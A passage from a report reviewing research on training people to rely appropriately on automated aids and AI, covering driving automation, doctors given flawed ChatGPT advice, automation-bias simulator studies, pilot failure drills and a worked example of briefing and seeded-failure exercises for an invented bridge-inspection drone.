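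The same three researchers then tested the training in a simulator in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (2023). They split 45 drivers equally into three groups, which received no training, a manual, or the videos plus an acronym for the steps of switching on the automation. Each driver faced five situations, some safe for automation and some unsafe.

Drivers trained with either the package or the manual made better decisions than untrained drivers. Those who used the package did not make better decisions than those who used the manual, but they had better mental models, found the decisions easier and felt less time pressure. Easier decisions could matter on a busy road, where drivers have less attention to spare. The paper also says the package can reduce collisions, but the experiment measured how drivers switched on the automation and did not count crashes.

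The manual may also have worked better in the experiment than it would in ordinary use, because the experimenters made sure that people read it, while owners can leave it unread. For an employer, the fair comparison is between a video course that staff must complete and a manual that some of them will never open.

The video course has a flaw that other trainers could easily copy. Of its 20 clips, 17 showed conditions in which the automation could not work reliably, and only three showed conditions in which it could. A driver who refused to switch it on in every clip would have been right 85 percent of the time. Such a course could teach people to refuse the automation without teaching them to tell the conditions apart. Trainers can avoid this by including enough safe cases that someone who always refuses scores poorly.

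### Limits and responsibilities

More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether lessons can speed up a takeover, in which the operator resumes control. Their study, *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (2026), divided 48 new drivers into three groups. The first group learned only how to operate a Level 3 car. The second also discussed real crashes and learned about the system's limits, the effects of distraction and a driver's legal responsibilities. The third had the same lessons as the second and also practised takeovers.

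Drivers in both of the fuller courses were faster to look back at the road and take over than those who had learned only the basics. Practice brought the widest benefits, including smoother steering, lower workload and fewer long glances away from the road. Some of these differences were barely statistically significant, and with so many measures, a few could be due to chance. The faster responses after lessons alone are much less likely to be due to chance.

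The lessons changed what drivers did, but reported trust did not differ between the groups. This is roughly the reverse of what Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994. A trainer who had used only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the course had no effect.

But the car prompted the drivers to take over, so the experiment tested how well they responded to a prompt, which is a different skill from noticing a failure that the car did not detect. The lessons also combined facts about the system with discussion of responsibility, so the result does not show which of the two helped.

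In 2024, DeGuzman and Donmez compared training about the driver's responsibility with training about the system's limits. According to Wang and colleagues, the responsibility training led to shorter takeover times. Teaching limits could also make people less interested in using the technology, particularly if they were new to it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Krampell and colleagues for the similar concern that awareness of limits may make drivers less willing to rely on a system.

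This seems to conflict with Beggiato's result that even the overcritical account did no lasting damage to trust. One possible reason is that his drivers came back for all three drives with the cruise control and so found out that most of the warnings were false. A driver who reads a long list of faults at home may never switch the system on, so nothing would correct her first impression. After a briefing that is mostly about limits, operators probably need to use the system soon in conditions where it works well.

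Telling people that they are responsible gives them a reason to watch, but it does not tell them what to watch for. If an operator feels responsible for every photograph the hypothetical drone takes but does not know that the drone has trouble with wet concrete, she will check them all with equal care and miss most of what the drone misses.

### Showing people where an aid fails

Many briefings give only one figure for a system's accuracy, which can lead operators to a poor decision. The invented drone finds 90 percent of cracks in dry concrete but 40 percent in wet. If half the cracks are in wet concrete, its overall figure is 65 percent, which doesn't show that difference. Suppose the crew find 75 percent by eye in either condition, and for each photograph they either accept the drone's result or search for themselves.

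A crew who know only the overall figures should ignore the drone and search every photograph themselves, because they find 75 percent of the cracks and the drone finds 65 percent. A crew who also know that the drone does worse on wet concrete can leave the dry photographs to the drone and search only the wet ones. The drone then finds 90 percent of the cracks in the dry half and the crew find 75 percent in the wet half, which is 82.5 percent in total with much less searching.

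The same reasoning applies to any aid. In each condition, the operator wants to rely on whichever is more accurate, the machine or the person. An operator who knows only their overall accuracy can pick the one that is better on average, but this is never more accurate than picking the better one in each condition. Choosing by condition helps most when the machine is much better than the person in some conditions and much worse in others. Computer scientists call the conditions in which a model does badly its error regions.

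In 2022 Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag turned this idea into a method for choosing what to show new users. The method assumes that a person facing a new case applies the lesson of the most similar training example, if one is close enough, and otherwise relies on what she already believed. A program picks the small set of examples that would most improve such a person's decisions. The researchers tested the method on people recruited online, who answered questions about text with an AI's help. The training improved the performance of people who drew the right lessons from the examples.

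One example can support several lessons. Suppose a trainer shows the crew a photograph of a damp, shaded joint where the drone missed a crack. One person may conclude that the drone is bad at joints, another that it is bad in shade. The trainer could rule out both conclusions with a second photograph of the same joint, equally shaded but dry, in which the drone did flag the crack.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues published a method that puts the lesson into words. A language model described each error region by contrasting the cases inside it with those outside. A short introduction based on these descriptions made people about 5 percentage points more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs. It did not clearly help people answer a set of general questions, but there the AI explained its answers, and people may already have had other clues about when to believe it.

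Two other experiments suggest that the same tutorial can affect people differently. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave people tutorials about a machine-learning model before they used its advice. People who were good at the task became less likely to overrely on the model in cases unlike those it was trained on, while people who were poor at the task relied on it as much as before. This is plausible because knowing that a model may be wrong doesn't help people much if they have no better answer.

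In an experiment with 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found that those who overrated their own performance tended to rely on an AI too little. A tutorial that showed them the AI's advice could be wrong helped them judge themselves more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately. But the same tutorial could make reliance less appropriate among people who underrated themselves. A trainer may therefore want to find out how good operators are at the job, and how good they think they are, before telling them about the machine's mistakes.

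These experiments are closer to what a trainer needs than most driver studies, because they measured whether people relied on the aid in the right cases. But they were short, and used online volunteers and models that are now old. Participants didn't have to remember an error region for six months or act on it while flying a drone. Trainers also can't teach error regions until someone has found them, and a software update can move them. Still, the drone trainer already has figures for dry and wet concrete, so she could tell the crew about the difference with almost no extra effort.

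### Doctors who had taken a course

Classroom courses on AI usually cover AI systems in general. A trial in Pakistan shows how much harm wrong AI advice can still do after a fairly long course. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

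Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 of the doctors to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval in the preprint of 8.3 to 19.7. Scores for the first choice of diagnosis were also lower with flawed advice,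 by an adjusted 18.3 points.

The average probably understates the gap in the three cases with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap in the flawed cases would be about 28 points each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT. The flawed advice could not have misled doctors who never looked at it, so the loss among those who did look may have been even larger.

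The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the harm. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 7, it made things worse.

To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give half of each group sound advice from ChatGPT and the other half flawed advice. They would measure how much worse each group did with flawed advice than with sound advice, and the difference between the groups would be the effect of the course. They would also need to check whether trained doctors made better use of the sound advice, because a course that made doctors ignore ChatGPT would protect them from its errors but also deprive them of its help.

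The trial also had no group of doctors working without AI, so it does not show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The 14-point difference combines the effect of losing a correct recommendation with the effect of receiving a wrong one.

A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that correct advice can help a lot. It randomly assigned doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI to work with either a language model or conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4 percent on average and those without it scored 42.6 percent. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

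Together, the two trials seem to show that doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad. Doctors with similar training did not get the full benefit of a good model in one trial and followed bad advice in the other. Some of the missed benefit may have another cause, since doctors may ask the model narrower questions than researchers do when they test it alone. But if doctors both reject good advice and accept bad advice, urging them to be more sceptical would fix the second problem and worsen the first.

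The companion trial doesn't show what training achieves either, because all its doctors were trained too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), found little difference between doctors with access to a language model (median score 76 percent) and those without (74 percent). The larger benefit in the Pakistani trial may not be due to its course, because the American doctors scored far higher without the model, which left it less room to help, and the trials differed in other ways.

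Medical schools have begun to combine teaching about AI with practice using it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a case to solve. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the rest. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same.

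Hayden and colleagues suggest that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. That may be true, but a student can say that a chatbot influenced her without meaning that it helped. Asking how sure she was of each ranking would have been a more direct test. The study also had no group without the lecture, so it cannot show what the lecture added.

General courses may struggle with errors like those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues for a simpler reason. The researchers chose where to put the errors, so doctors could not have avoided them by learning where ChatGPT-4o usually fails. They could catch the errors only by working out the diagnosis independently and noticing that it conflicted with the model's answer. The trial is therefore a hard test of general AI literacy, but weaker evidence about courses that teach one system's known weaknesses. Researchers have since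 tried a behavioural nudge with 72 AI-trained doctors (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### A chatbot and a system that acts

The medical results apply only partly to drones and cars. A doctor decides when to consult a chatbot and can make her own diagnosis first. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and in a clinic the chatbot's advice would not affect a patient until the doctor or a colleague acted on it. The main danger is therefore a commission error, in which the doctor follows wrong advice. An autonomous system keeps going unless somebody stops it, so its operator can also cause harm by failing to notice a problem.

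A language model's errors may also look different from a drone's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, and that an answer can be partly correct. An operator can see a drone turn towards a railway line, but she may have only a few seconds to respond, and may not have time to recall a lesson that she could recall in 12 minutes.

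The invented drone presents both problems. It acts when it flies, but it gives advice when it flags a mark on a photograph, and the crew can then take their time and compare another angle. A written briefing is more likely to help with the photographs than with the flying, because the crew can keep the notes beside them while they work.

### Whether a little knowledge makes things worse

A short course could also make people confident enough to rely on a machine without teaching them enough to see when it is wrong. The best evidence for this comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a national security setting, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answers.

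People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves.

This finding does not show that short courses cause overreliance, because the researchers randomly varied the advice but only measured how much people already knew about AI. People who knew a little may already have been keener on technology, which could explain both their knowledge and their reliance. The participants were also members of the public doing a brief task with no real aircraft at stake.

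What operators know about AI probably matters as well. Knowing that a particular drone misses most cracks in wet concrete gives them a reason to check its photographs of wet concrete, while knowing that AI can recognise aircraft and write computer code gives them a reason to be impressed by it. A short course that taught only AI's general abilities could plausibly make reliance worse. A trainer can guard against this by testing whether operators can predict the system's mistakes.

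### A briefing for the drone's crew

The trainer for the invented drone has an hour with the crew before they first use it. Based on the experiments, there is probably a better use of that hour than the manufacturer's presentation, which describes the software and ends with an accuracy figure.

She first spends ten minutes explaining the drone's limits and the crew's responsibilities. She then shows 20 photographs, one at a time, and asks each person to write down whether the drone flagged a defect and whether it was right. The set includes pairs that show the same crack wet and dry, and stains that look like cracks from only one angle. The drone is right in half the photographs, so nobody can score well by trusting every result or rejecting every result. After each answer, she reveals what the drone did and explains why.

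The crew finish by predicting the drone's mistakes in ten new photographs, without feedback. Someone who can predict the mistakes only in the familiar photographs may have memorised the answers. If several people make the same error on the new ones, such as blaming shade for a mistake caused by damp, the trainer has probably chosen misleading examples and should replace them.

The half-and-half mix might leave the crew thinking that the drone is no better than guessing, when in normal use it is right far more than half the time. The trainer should tell them this and give them the real figures for how often it is right on dry and wet concrete.

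This kind of lesson is less suited to some of the six failures. The crew can learn in a minute that "hold" may let the drone drift when it has lost its position, and they will then pass a written question about it. But an operator who has pressed "hold" in every earlier difficulty may still press it when the bridge is two metres away, so she needs to have practised flying the drone clear by hand.

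## Practising with system failures

An operator who has read that a system can fail may then spend weeks watching it work. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how an operator tends to trust an aid a little more, and put a little less effort into checking it, each time it gives good advice. When the operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they have saved time and skip the next one more readily. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue.

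A failure can reverse the process, because the operator learns how useful a check would have been. It also gives her practice at noticing failures. A crew member operating the invented drone may know from the manual that a frozen map means the drone has lost its position, but still overlook the frozen map during a radio call.

If this reasoning is right, people who have experienced a failure should do better than people who have only heard that one might occur. Psychologists in Berlin tested this in a series of experiments.

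### Two missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports on 24 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system automatically kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within set ranges, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the repair steps, which the student carried out. Besides checking the aid, the students had to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

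Students could check the tank levels, flow rates and graphs whenever they liked. Each one stayed hidden until a student clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of every reading that each student looked at.

On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, they started using the aid. The researchers told everyone that it might fail and they should cross-check it. Everyone then trained on ten faults. For half the students, the aid caught all ten, and for the other half, it raised no alarm for two. The students logged each fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done, so that all students whose aid had missed faults would know about it by the end of training.

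The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to two missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

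Both groups had heard the same warning, but it did little for the students who had only the warning. When the aid reported no trouble, the exposed students opened about a third more readings than the others did. Opening the readings is the only way to find a fault that the aid has missed.

However, the 80 percent is only eight people out of ten, and the 18.2 percent is only two out of 11. The researchers excluded one student who ignored the instructions, and judging by the percentages, two or three more are missing from these comparisons. Chance alone would produce so large a gap in fewer than one in a hundred experiments, so exposure probably helped. But if two of the eight who missed the fault had noticed it, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The true benefit could easily be much smaller than 62 percentage points.

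The gap between the groups had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm. Most of the students who had only heard the warning caught this one, after working through the first. The second fault may have been easier to spot, but the improvement fits the idea that people can learn from experiencing one failure what they did not learn from a warning.

Without special training, operators may not learn to check from real failures. In the simulation, a fault that nobody noticed soon drove a reading far out of range. But if the drone misses a crack and the crew pass the joint as sound, nothing happens that day, and they may never find out. They can go on for years without the experience that taught the Berlin students to check.

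### One kind of failure at a time

About 74 percent of the students accepted the false diagnosis at the end of the test, with almost no difference between the groups. The exposed students had learned to look for faults when the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. On average, the students opened only 60 percent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis.

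Bahner and colleagues compare this with an earlier companion experiment from the same laboratory, also with 24 participants, in which the aid never missed an alarm but gave some trainees false diagnoses. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. They did not seem to check more when there was no alarm, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and treat it with caution.

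People therefore appear to learn to check the function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each automated function and the ways it can fail. For the invented drone, this means a separate exercise for each of the six types of failure. A crew that has only practised finding missed cracks still needs to practise rejecting false flags and noticing that the mode label has changed.

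The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks, because an experiment with about 11 people in each group could easily fail to detect that exposure had cut commission errors from, say, 80 percent to 60. Some benefit may carry over from one kind of failure to another, but a trainer can't count on it. Practising each kind is safer, though it makes the course longer.

The result is also encouraging. If distrust stays with the function that failed, operators can learn that the drone misses cracks in wet concrete without doubting its flying. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has high specificity. However, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function could spread to others.

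### Looking without seeing

About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong, as a careful operator is supposed to do.

Manzey and colleagues studied this in two larger experiments with a revised version of the same simulation. In one, 18 students followed the aid's first false diagnosis, and 11 of those had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error spent far longer than usual on each reading once the numbers did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right.

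In the other experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had just looked at, and three of those said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only the fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, but he followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason.

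Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a problem for employers who respond to automation bias by adding checklist steps, because operators can complete every step without paying attention to what they find, and the log will still record a complete check.

A trainer could ask the operator to predict what she will see before she looks. Suppose the drone flags a crack and the crew are about to open a second photograph taken from another angle. One of them first says what would count against the flag, such as the dark line fading or moving with the light, and then compares the photograph with that expectation. None of the Berlin experiments tried this, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would help with the lapse of attention the researchers observed.

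### What training cannot prevent

The Berlin results seem to conflict with a 2010 review that one of the same researchers co-wrote. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

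Two studies of crews help explain their pessimism. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs of students with students working alone on a simulated flying task. The pairs were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A year later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a similar experiment with professional aircrews. Having a second pilot did not eliminate the errors. The researchers also found no effect from training about automation bias or from display prompts to verify the automation's information.

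So training did reduce one kind of error in one of these studies. Both courses also taught people about the bias, which is closer to the warning every student in Berlin received than to the missed alarms only half of them experienced. The doctors in Pakistan had also taken a general course on AI, and flawed advice still misled them.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people with no flying experience either 30 or 60 minutes of training on an automated flight simulation. Participants became more complacent when the automation was consistently reliable, and the researchers report no benefit from the extra half-hour. We would expect this from the feedback loop, because longer practice with a system that works also gives people more time to learn not to check it.

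In the 2008 experiment, exposure to failures seems to have made omission errors rarer but did not prevent them, since two of the 11 exposed students overlooked the first fault that came without an alarm. Two years after the review, Manzey himself, with Reichenbach and Onnasch, suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure to automation bias.

On this reading, the review and the experiments are compatible. No known course eliminates automation bias, courses that describe it have had mixed results, and more hours with a reliable system are unlikely to help. Operators may still make a particular error less often if they practise with the failure that causes it, but employers should expect some trained operators to make the error and plan for it.

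### How long the lesson lasts

The experiment with 88 students also gives some idea of how long the effect of a failure lasts. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that every student first had to pass a 45-minute test of their skills without the aid. The researchers also told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it.

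For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the working session was false. The aid then gave every student either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over the two hours, students who had seen the failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent among the others, and this difference did not shrink even as trust recovered. A trainer would want both the renewed trust in a good aid and the continued checking.

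The error counts are less reassuring. After half an hour, six of the 22 students without the early failure followed the false diagnosis, and none of the 22 with it did. After two hours, three students without it and two with it followed the false diagnosis. The protection may have faded, or the change may be chance, and there were too few errors to tell. In any case, two hours is short compared with a job that lasts for years.

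*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a driving study, found that extra watchfulness can disappear within minutes. Forty people sat in a simulated Level 3 car and could watch YouTube videos while it drove. On the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early in the drive or late. Trust fell by about a third on average, with no clear difference between early and late failures.

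The drivers who experienced the failures early fully regained their trust before the end of the drive. They looked at the road more when the car swerved but then went back to their videos, and by the end they were watching the road no more than at the beginning.

Ebinger and colleagues mainly worry about the period of reduced trust, when drivers lose the benefits of the automation. A trainer has more reason to worry about how quickly trust returned to normal, although it isn't clear that the drivers were wrong. The car was working properly again, and a Level 3 system is meant to let people look away.

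The Berlin students may have kept checking when the drivers did not because they had a specific check to make each time the aid gave a diagnosis, and hours of practice in making it. The drivers could respond only by watching the road in general, which meant giving up the video. Nobody had told them about the system's limits or explained the swerve, so they could not know when it might happen again. The two experiments were very different, so comparing them proves nothing, but it suggests that practising with a failure should teach the operator a specific habit to follow in response to a specific cue.

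### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Operators can also learn to handle a failure only in the form they have practised. NASA psychologist Casner and airline pilots Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they were in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in circumstances that differed from the usual drill, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

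Geven's explanation is that pilots who know what is coming in a drill never have to recognise it, and recognition is a skill people have to learn. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder for other reasons, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training. It does show that a perfect score in a predictable drill is weak evidence of how someone will cope outside it.

In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots, who practised engine and rudder failures for half an hour in a simulated light aircraft of a type few of them knew well. Half the pilots knew before each run what would fail, and repeated the runs with little change. The others knew only that something would go wrong. Their runs alternated between engine and rudder failures, and varied in the timing of the failure, the wind and the side affected. These pilots took longer to identify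 the problems during practice, so an instructor watching both groups might well have preferred the predictable course.

In the test, the pilots flew from an airport they had not used in practice. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with the unpredictable training landed on the runway. Of the ten with the predictable training, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

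Before this test, the pilots had faced another surprise, a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to their practice. The two groups handled it about equally well. Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' grasp of engine and rudder failures, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. This is another reason to practise each type of failure. The experiment was small, though, and the test came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the advantage would have lasted a month.

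Van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, tried a similar approach with autopilot problems rather than failures of the aircraft. Ten private pilots had to diagnose the problems without knowing what was coming, and ten others trained on the same scenarios with advance information. The pilots without advance information then did somewhat better on new problems, and the others did somewhat better on problems they had already seen.

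Neither difference was statistically significant. Both were of medium size, and an experiment with ten people per group would miss a real difference of that size about four times out of five. The result is so uncertain that it is no evidence against unpredictable training, but it does mean that the support for such training comes mostly from a test of flying skill. The pattern is also plausible, because a predictable drill may be the best preparation for operators who will only ever face one fault in one form, although few operators have such a job.

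### Running a seeded-failure exercise

A seeded failure is one that a trainer deliberately inserts into training or a test. The trainer for the invented drone wants her crew to practise handling the loss of the drone's position. She uses a simulator because the real drone could hit the bridge.

1. She briefs the crew. They hear that the drone will fail at some point in the next two days, but not when or how, and that mistakes will not count against them. Each of them practises flying the drone clear of the bridge by hand, so that nobody has to learn the manoeuvre during the emergency.
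2. The crew fly several normal inspections. They also write notes and answer radio calls about the road closure, so that other tasks compete for their attention.
3. On one flight, the map position freezes while the video keeps moving. The trainer gives no hint. If she usually sits at the back, she stays there, since a crew will soon learn that trouble follows when she stands up.
4. The crew deal with it until the drone is safe and they have listed the photographs to repeat. If someone presses "hold", the simulated drone drifts into the bridge, and the trainer lets it.
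5. She debriefs them with a recording. Before playing it, she asks each person what they noticed and when. She then shows the moment at which the map first froze, how many seconds passed before anyone reacted, and what they were looking at instead.

On a later flight, the same failure occurs in another form. The map jumps instead of freezing, or the drone is on the other side of the bridge in a gusty wind. The crew should learn to recognise when the map and video don't match, whatever the map is doing.

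A crew that rarely flies the drone needs to complete the recovery in each run, even though stopping once somebody spots the failure would save time. The other large experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that operators lose practice when automation acts for them. Its 56 students managed faults by hand at the beginning and again at the end, and most worked with an aid in between. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did not improve at stabilising the system by hand, while the others did.

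Missed defects need a different exercise, because nothing alerts the crew when they overlook one. The trainer can take an old set of photographs in which inspectors have confirmed every defect, and delete some of the drone's correct flags. The crew search the set as they would on a working day and write down what they find. She then shows them the defects they missed, just as the Berlin experimenters gave feedback after each unit. Without this feedback, the crew would learn from the exercise that they can trust the drone when it flags nothing.

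She should delete flags mostly from photographs of damp concrete, where the drone actually misses cracks. If she deletes them at random, the crew will learn that failures can occur anywhere and won't know where to look. She must also keep the altered set separate from the real inspection records, where a deleted flag could hide a dangerous crack.

Operators need more practice at checks that take more effort. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students nearly always confirmed a diagnosis when doing so took only a few clicks. They checked less thoroughly when they had to adjust the system and watch how it responded, especially with the most automated aid. The drone's crew can easily open a second photograph, but inspecting a joint by hand means sending someone up in a lift. At least one exercise should therefore end with a joint whose condition can be determined only by hand, so that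 the crew practise asking for that inspection.

### How many failures to include

In the 2008 experiment, the aid missed two of the ten training faults. A trainer has to make failures this frequent because a crew might otherwise wait months for one. As with the half-and-half photographs in the briefing, the crew may mistake the failure rate in the exercise for the real one.

Suppose the drone normally finds 90 percent of cracks in dry concrete, but only half of them in an exercise with too many seeded failures. A crew who believed the exercise result would search every photograph themselves. Since they find 75 percent of these cracks by eye, they would miss 25 out of 100 on a real bridge, where the drone would miss 10, and they would spend many more hours searching.

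A crew can come to distrust the whole machine if too many things go wrong in one afternoon. After a frozen map, a dirty lens, three missed cracks and an unannounced mode change, they have little chance of working out which conditions caused which failure, and the simplest explanation is that the drone is no good. A trainer can avoid this by practising one type of failure in each session, together with cases in which the drone copes well under similar conditions. If the drone in the exercise misses a crack in one wet joint, it should find some cracks in other wet joints, as the real drone would.

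The figure of about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure comes from students' ratings of trust in a single simulated task, so it is only a rough guide for drones. Still, it suggests that a morning with five failures and ten normal runs will leave people distrustful of the system. Normal cases need not take long, since a crew can judge 40 photographs in the time it takes to fly one simulated inspection.

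Bahner and colleagues did not measure whether the exposed students also rejected more correct diagnoses. The drone's trainer can check this with her own crew by mixing correct flags into the photographs that follow each failure and counting how many the crew reject. If they reject more correct flags on dry concrete than they did before the exercise, she has made them too suspicious. She should then tell them how many failures she inserted, repeat the drone's real figures for wet and dry concrete, and give them a session in which the drone performs as it normally does.

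## Practising teamwork with the machine

Two operators can each do well in every exercise so far and still fail as a crew. Suppose both members of the invented drone's crew see the map freeze. Both know what to do, but they have never practised deciding who will do it. Each assumes the other is taking over, so nobody flies the drone for ten seconds.

A human-machine team consists of people and autonomous systems that share a task, exchange information and adjust to each other. By practising together, its members learn who needs which information and when, who may decide, how to pass on a task, and how to carry on when the machine fails or stops communicating. Practice also shows them whether their messages arrive in time to be useful, which a manual cannot do.

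People who work together also learn each other's habits and can step in when a colleague falls behind. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (2020), US Navy training researchers Anania, Atkinson and colleagues doubt that current machines can share this kind of understanding, so people have to communicate with them differently. An operator may be able to tell from a colleague's tone of voice that she is unsure, but with a machine the operator has to know where it displays its status and what each mode means.

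Teams need to settle who has authority before the work starts. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes that they write down which tasks a robot may do alone, which need supervision, what will trigger a change from one to the other, and who is morally and legally responsible for what the robot does. If a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs help to get out, for example, Webb and Hunt want it to pass the decision to a person, who should already know that the decision is hers.

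### Thirty teams and a pretend machine

Few researchers have tested how to train people to work in teams with autonomous systems. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) formed 30 teams of three to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator sent the pilot each target and its speed and height limits. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on a speed and height that suited the camera settings. After taking the picture, the photographer told the others whether it was good enough to move on.

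The 60 participants worked as navigators and photographers and communicated by text. The researchers told them that the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills. In fact, a person working for the researchers played the pilot from another room, following a script.

Every team had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, but the content differed. Ten teams had control training, which covered the basic tasks and controls.

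Ten others had coordination training. Their slides showed what information each person had and encouraged them to share it. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by offering information early and asking for anything that was late. The pilot waited 20 seconds before asking for late information, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups.

The last ten had trust-calibration training. Their slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes, and included instructions to persist if it didn't respond properly. During practice the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted the participants to resend the message.

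The teams then flew five missions of 40 minutes each. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. Some were equipment failures, such as a photographer's screen losing its flight data. In others, the pilot itself misunderstood messages or applied the wrong speed and height. In a simulated cyberattack, it flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

Johnson and colleagues had compared the best and worst teams in an earlier experiment. The best teams had shared information promptly when equipment failed and persisted with the pilot when it made mistakes. The researchers therefore expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust-calibration training to help with the pilot's failures, but neither prediction came true.

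| Measure | Coordination training compared with control | Trust-calibration training compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures overcome in time | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Pilot failures overcome in time | More | No improvement |
| Efficiency at photographing targets | Higher | No clear difference |
| Information offered per request | Higher | No clear difference |
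| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination training taught people to offer information before anyone asked for it, and they kept doing so after the pilot went back to the normal script. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to entrainment, in which team members match one another's timing. That may be right, but these teams had also seen slides encouraging them to share information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pilot's example from that of the instruction.

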